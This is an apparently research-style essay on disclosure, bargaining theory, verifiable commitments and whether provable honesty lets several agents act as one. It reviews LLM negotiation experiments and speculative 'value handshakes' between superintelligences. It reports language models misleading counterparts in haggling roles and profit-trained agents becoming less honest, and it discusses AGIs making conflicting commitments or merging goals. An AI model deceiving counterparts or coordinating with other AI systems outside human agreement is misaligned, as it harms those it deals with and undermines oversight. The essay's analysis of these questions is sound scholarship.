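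The effect differed in other markets. When two agents swapped two kinds of goods, exact values lowered GPT-6 Sol's gains from 98% to 91% of the maximum but raised Claude Sonnet 5's from 72% to 86%. With ten kinds of goods, exact values helped nine of the ten models, probably because good swaps were harder to find. Exact values help agents find gains but also help them fight over those gains. When a mediator with full information proposed the trades, the agents came close to the maximum gains.

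### Goals that come from a prompt

In disclosure theory, a sender's interests are fixed. But a language model told to act as a salesman gains nothing from a high price, and its instructions compete with whatever its training has taught it about being honest and helpful. GPT-5.5 almost revealed the truth when playing a manager but misled its counterpart when playing a haggler, so the setting can matter more than the conflict of interest. A sceptical receiver needs to know the sender's interests, which is difficult if the sender's behaviour depends on how its task is worded.

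Training can change behaviour more deeply than prompting. When Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained agents to make larger profits, the agents struck better deals but became less honest. *Loyal Agents* (2026) trained agents to protect the people they represent by withholding information, while requiring them to be truthful. The trained agents leaked less information, and a check of 500 replies from each model found no sign that they made more false statements. Such agents would be better subjects for a disclosure game than agents that have only read their goal in a prompt.

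The models have also probably read about many of these games. When Hasani Balyani and colleagues told GPT-5.5 how many ranges the theory allows at a bias of 0.01, it stated the borders of all seven ranges, to six decimal places, in 80% of its messages. It may have calculated them or recognized a textbook problem, and the experiment can't show which. A model could likewise treat silence as bad news in a game that resembles Milgrom's but miss the same inference in an insurance claim. MixTalk's rankings changed little across its three stories, but all three used the same rules and almost the same instructions.

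## Does provable honesty turn several agents into one?

When Erdogan and colleagues gave trading agents exact knowledge of how much the others valued the goods, many of them haggled harder and missed trades that would have helped both sides. This knowledge did not lead to unification, the process by which several agents come to act as one agent with one set of goals. But besides facts like these, an agent might also prove its goals or its commitments.

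### What is proof of facts worth?

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, studied a seller who owns an object and a buyer who may want it. Each knows only their own value for the object. Suppose both values are equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1. Trade is worthwhile whenever the buyer's value is higher, which happens half the time. If they traded every time it was worthwhile, their combined gain would average 1/6 over all cases, including those without a trade.

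No bargaining rules can achieve this if both sides are free to walk away and nobody subsidizes them. The seller wants to overstate his value and the buyer wants to understate hers. This temptation disappears if the buyer pays the seller's stated value and the seller receives the buyer's, because neither can then change their own price by lying. But each side then gets the whole gain from trade, so an outsider has to contribute an amount equal to that gain, which is 1/6 on average. Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that no smaller subsidy would work.

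Without a subsidy, the best possible rules produce a trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. One simple game that achieves this has both sides name a price at the same time and trade at the average if the buyer's price is higher. In equilibrium, a seller with value v asks for 2v/3 + 1/4 and a buyer with value v offers 2v/3 + 1/12. If the object is worth 0.4 to the seller and 0.6 to the buyer, the seller asks for about 0.52, the buyer offers about 0.48, and they miss a trade that would have produced a total gain of 0.2.

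To find the average gain, let d be the amount by which the buyer's value exceeds the seller's. Its density is 1 − d, so the gain is

∫ d(1 − d) dd, from ¼ to 1, = 9/64 ≈ 0.141.

The possible gain is 1/6, or about 0.167, and the two sides lose about 16% of it because of private information. They miss 44% of the worthwhile trades, but those are the least valuable ones.

According to lecture notes from Ohio State University, the theorem assumes traders can't prove their values. If they could, they might recover the missing 16%. They would also have to agree how to split the gain, because a buyer who proves her value to a seller who is free to set the price gets none of it. If a binding rule set the price halfway between the two proven values and allowed no trade without proof, both would disclose and every worthwhile trade would happen. The buyer would still want a lower price than the seller.

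The same notes show that changing who owns the object at the start can remove the reason to lie and achieve the whole gain without proof. Suppose each side starts with half of the object. Both state their values, and whoever states the higher value buys the other's half for a third of that stated value. Someone who overstates may pay too much, and someone who understates may sell too cheaply. Since neither knows in advance who will be the buyer, honesty is best for both, and both expect to do better than by keeping their halves.

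### When there is nothing left to find out

Proving facts is useless if both sides already know them. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. So both defect and get 1, although both know they could have had 3.

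Proof of goals doesn't help in the prisoner's dilemma either, because the table already shows what each player wants, and a player who was certain that the other would cooperate would still defect. It would help in Gyarmathy and Lukyanov's conflict model, where a normal group attacks only because it fears that the other group is bad. Two normal groups that could prove what they wanted could both hold back.

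If one player bound itself to cooperate, the other would defect and collect 5. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* explains that the commitment has to be conditional. In the game it proposes, each agent announces an action, then decides whether to accept the joint plan, and the plan binds them only if all accept. Mutual cooperation is now an equilibrium, because if a player refuses the plan, the other is free to defect, and the player who refused gets 1 instead of 3.

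Moshe Tennenholtz's 2004 model of program equilibrium achieves the same thing with computer programs that can read each other's code. Each player submits a program to play on its behalf. Suppose both submit one that cooperates if the other program is identical to it and defects otherwise. Both then get 3, and a player who switches to any other program gets at most 1. The players must be sure that the programs they read are the ones that will run, but they don't need reputations or a second meeting.

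Tennenholtz showed that programs can support any feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could guarantee itself. DiGiovanni and Clifton used conditional disclosure to extend this kind of result to players with private information. Both results only establish which outcomes are possible, and two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium.

Commitments can even cause conflict. If two agents each bind themselves to accept no less than 60% of a prize, they can't both get what they insist on. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *When would AGIs engage in conflict?* warns that artificial general intelligences (AI systems that could match people at most tasks) might make incompatible commitments. Verification helps only if each agent can see the other's commitment before making its own, or can make its own conditional on the other's.

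### Merging goals

Two players with matching programs still want different things, so they may need a new agreement for each new game. More radically, they could merge their goals. Yvain (2011) used the term "values handshake" in a story about superintelligences in different star systems, some pairs of which adopt the average of their values. *Value handshakes*, a page on the forum LessWrong, suggests that two superintelligences that trusted each other could merge instead of fighting. The merged system would weight each side's values by its strength, or its chance of winning a war.

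*Values handshakes*, a related page, compares merging with giving each side half the universe. If some resources are better for making paperclips and others for making thumbtacks, the merged system can put each to its best use without trading. It would also deal with any third party as a single agent.

Suppose one mine can yield 10 paperclips or 5 thumbtacks, and another can yield 5 paperclips or 10 thumbtacks. One agent wants paperclips and the other wants thumbtacks. If each agent takes half of each mine, they make 7.5 of each product. A successor that values the two products equally makes 10 of each.

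However, averaging the agents' goals does not average their results. Suppose the paperclip agent is stronger, so the successor values a paperclip at 0.7 and a thumbtack at 0.3. The second mine is then worth 3.5 as paperclips and 3 as thumbtacks, so the successor makes 15 paperclips and no thumbtacks. If the agents had divided both mines 70 to 30, they would have made 10.5 paperclips and 4.5 thumbtacks. The weaker agent should therefore refuse a merger in which the weights only match the agents' relative strength.

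The Center on Long-Term Risk describes a version of the handshake that avoids this problem, in which the agents build a successor whose goal is to carry out a treaty. The treaty could reserve the first mine and 30% of the second for paperclips, which would yield 11.5 paperclips and 7 thumbtacks. This is better for both agents than dividing the mines.

Writers on the subject also disagree about how much weight each side should get. Oesterheld argues that agents who want the full gains from trade should all maximize the same impartially weighted sum of everyone's goals. If they traded off paperclips against thumbtacks at different rates in different places, they could usually rearrange production to make more of both. He was writing about civilizations that are too far apart to check anything about each other and would have to rely on the similarity of their reasoning. The Center on Long-Term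 Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* says that compromises are necessarily weighted by power, since those with more power can hold out for more of what they want.

In a handshake, agents must prove their goals as well as their commitments. Suppose one agent wants a room at 22 degrees, another wants it at 18, and their successor will aim for the average of what they say they want. If the second agent is honest, the first can get its 22 degrees by claiming to want 26. Each agent would also have to check that the successor had the agreed goals and that the other agent had handed over its resources. No AI systems have carried out such a handshake.

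### What does a group need to be an agent?

Christian List and Philip Pettit's *Group Agency* (2011) gives a more general account, in which an agent has beliefs about the world and goals for it, and acts on those goals in light of its beliefs. A group can be an agent too, but only if its beliefs and goals are reasonably consistent, and its members' honesty doesn't guarantee that.

Suppose three partners agree to launch a product if and only if it is safe and will sell. They vote on each question.

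| | Is it safe? | Will it sell? | Should we launch it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partner 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Partner 2 | yes | no | no |
| Partner 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Every partner is consistent and honest, but one majority believes the product is safe, another believes it will sell, and a third votes against launching it. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that no voting rule can always avoid such contradictions if it accepts every consistent set of opinions, gives all members an equal say and treats every question the same way. The partners could vote only on safety and sales and let those answers decide the launch, but they would then launch a product that two of the three think they shouldn't.

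Verified facts would help these partners. If partner 3 could prove that the product was unsafe, the other two would change their minds. If all three had seen each other's evidence in full and interpreted it the same way, they would have no factual disagreements left to vote on.

Agents' goals are harder to combine than their information. Suppose three partners all know the facts about projects A, B and C. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so majority voting gives the group no consistent ranking, even if each partner can prove their preferences.

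Proof can therefore give a group shared beliefs, and commitments can make its members carry out its decisions. The group still needs a rule for combining its members' goals into one consistent set, such as a value handshake, because neither proof nor commitments provide one. List and Pettit also ask how to organize a group so that members have good reason to report honestly and do their part. Proof and commitments help most with that problem.

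### Teams that hide more than their members would

Onuchic and Ramos (2025), in *Disclosure by Groups*, find that groups that can prove things to outsiders typically don't disclose everything when their members' interests conflict, whereas a single sender would.

In the earlier example with two partners who must both agree to publish their results, suppose each agrees only if her own result is above c. She is indifferent at c, so c must equal the result that outsiders expect of her when the team publishes nothing. The team publishes with probability (1 − c)², and a partner's published result then averages (1 + c)/2. Since her results average ½ overall,

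½ = c[1 − (1 − c)²] + (1 − c)² · (1 + c)/2.

This simplifies to c(c² − 3c + 1) = 0. The possible solutions are c = 0, which is full disclosure, and c = (3 − √5)/2, the cutoff of about 0.38 in that example. In roughly three quarters of the silent cases, one partner wanted to publish and the other stopped her.

In *Disclosure and Incentives in Teams* (2023), an earlier version of this work, Onuchic and Ramos prove that whenever a team withholds some results, outsiders assume the worst about any member who could have published alone, but they can be more lenient towards members who couldn't. Full disclosure is also always an equilibrium, because if outsiders assume the worst about everyone when results are withheld, every member has a reason to publish.

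Onuchic and Ramos show that a team whose partners' results always rise and fall together behaves like one individual and discloses everything, whatever its rules for deciding. So if a team stays silent when it clearly has evidence that is free to show, and outsiders know how to interpret silence, it is probably still several agents. *Disclosure in Groups* (Avoyan and Onuchic, 2025) reports an experiment in which evaluators were generally sceptical of silence, but how the group decided affected which members they doubted most.

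Onuchic and Ramos nevertheless find that when effort mostly benefits teammates, giving each partner a veto over publication creates stronger incentives to work than letting anyone publish alone. When both must agree, a partner who improves her teammate's result makes him more willing to publish, which lets her show her own. She gains little from improving his result if either can publish alone.

### Bandwidth, proof or shared interests?

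Few writers have asked directly what turns several agents into one, so the general answers are partly reconstructions from narrower work.

Michael Levin comes closest to saying that bandwidth turns several agents into one, in his account of cells that share signals through gap junctions. Extending this to agents in general goes beyond his claim, but the argument would be that agents have secrets and separate plans only because they exchange so little information. Even agents with identical goals need to communicate. For example, two rescue boats without radios may search the same bay and leave another unsearched, even if both crews want to save everyone.

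But two players in a prisoner's dilemma can talk for as long as they like and still defect, and extra messages do little for a sender whom the receiver has good reason to doubt. Gap junctions also do more than carry messages, because a cell can't tell its neighbour's signal from its own. The equivalent for two computer programs would be reading and writing each other's memory. Reading would let each program check the other's claims, and writing could change the other's goals. Bandwidth of this kind might well unify agents, but it would do so by providing proof or shared goals.

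Stuart West and co-authors give aligned interests the main role in the evolution of new organisms. The claim that only aligned interests can unify agents of any kind is a reconstruction that goes further than theirs. In its favour, half-ownership makes traders honest without proof, and partners whose results rise and fall together disclose as a single sender would. Agents with the same goals can also deal with situations that no treaty foresaw, where agents bound only by a treaty will go their own ways.

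Interests can change, though. If the two players in the prisoner's dilemma had to split their combined payoffs equally, each would want the highest total. Cooperating raises the total from 5 to 6 if the other player cooperates and from 2 to 5 if the other defects, so both would cooperate. Their interests would be aligned, but only because they could rely on the agreement to share.

Supporters of verification usually claim that it helps agents avoid conflict, not that it unifies them. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* cites theories of international relations in which nations fight mainly because they can't make reliable peace agreements. In its work on AI conflict, the organization treats better disclosure and commitment as reasons for optimism, but adds that strategic pressures early in the development of powerful AI could still lead to conflict.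 It defines costly conflict as an outcome that everyone involved would exchange for another available one. Agents can avoid such conflict and remain separate. The value handshake comes closer to unification, but the general claim that verifiability turns agents into one is again a reconstruction.

The best argument that provable honesty turns several agents into one comes from Tennenholtz's theorem. If a merged agent's choices would leave each party at least as well off as it could guarantee itself, separate agents with verified commitments could make the same choices, and an outsider watching them play couldn't tell the difference. The theorem doesn't show that they will settle on those choices, and it covers only games whose rules they know in advance. Verification therefore seems more promising as a way for agents with different goals to merge safely than as a substitute for shared goals.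 An agent about to hand its resources to a joint successor needs proof of what the successor will do, because it may not be able to take them back. Agents that already share a goal need much less proof, since none of them gains by misleading the others.
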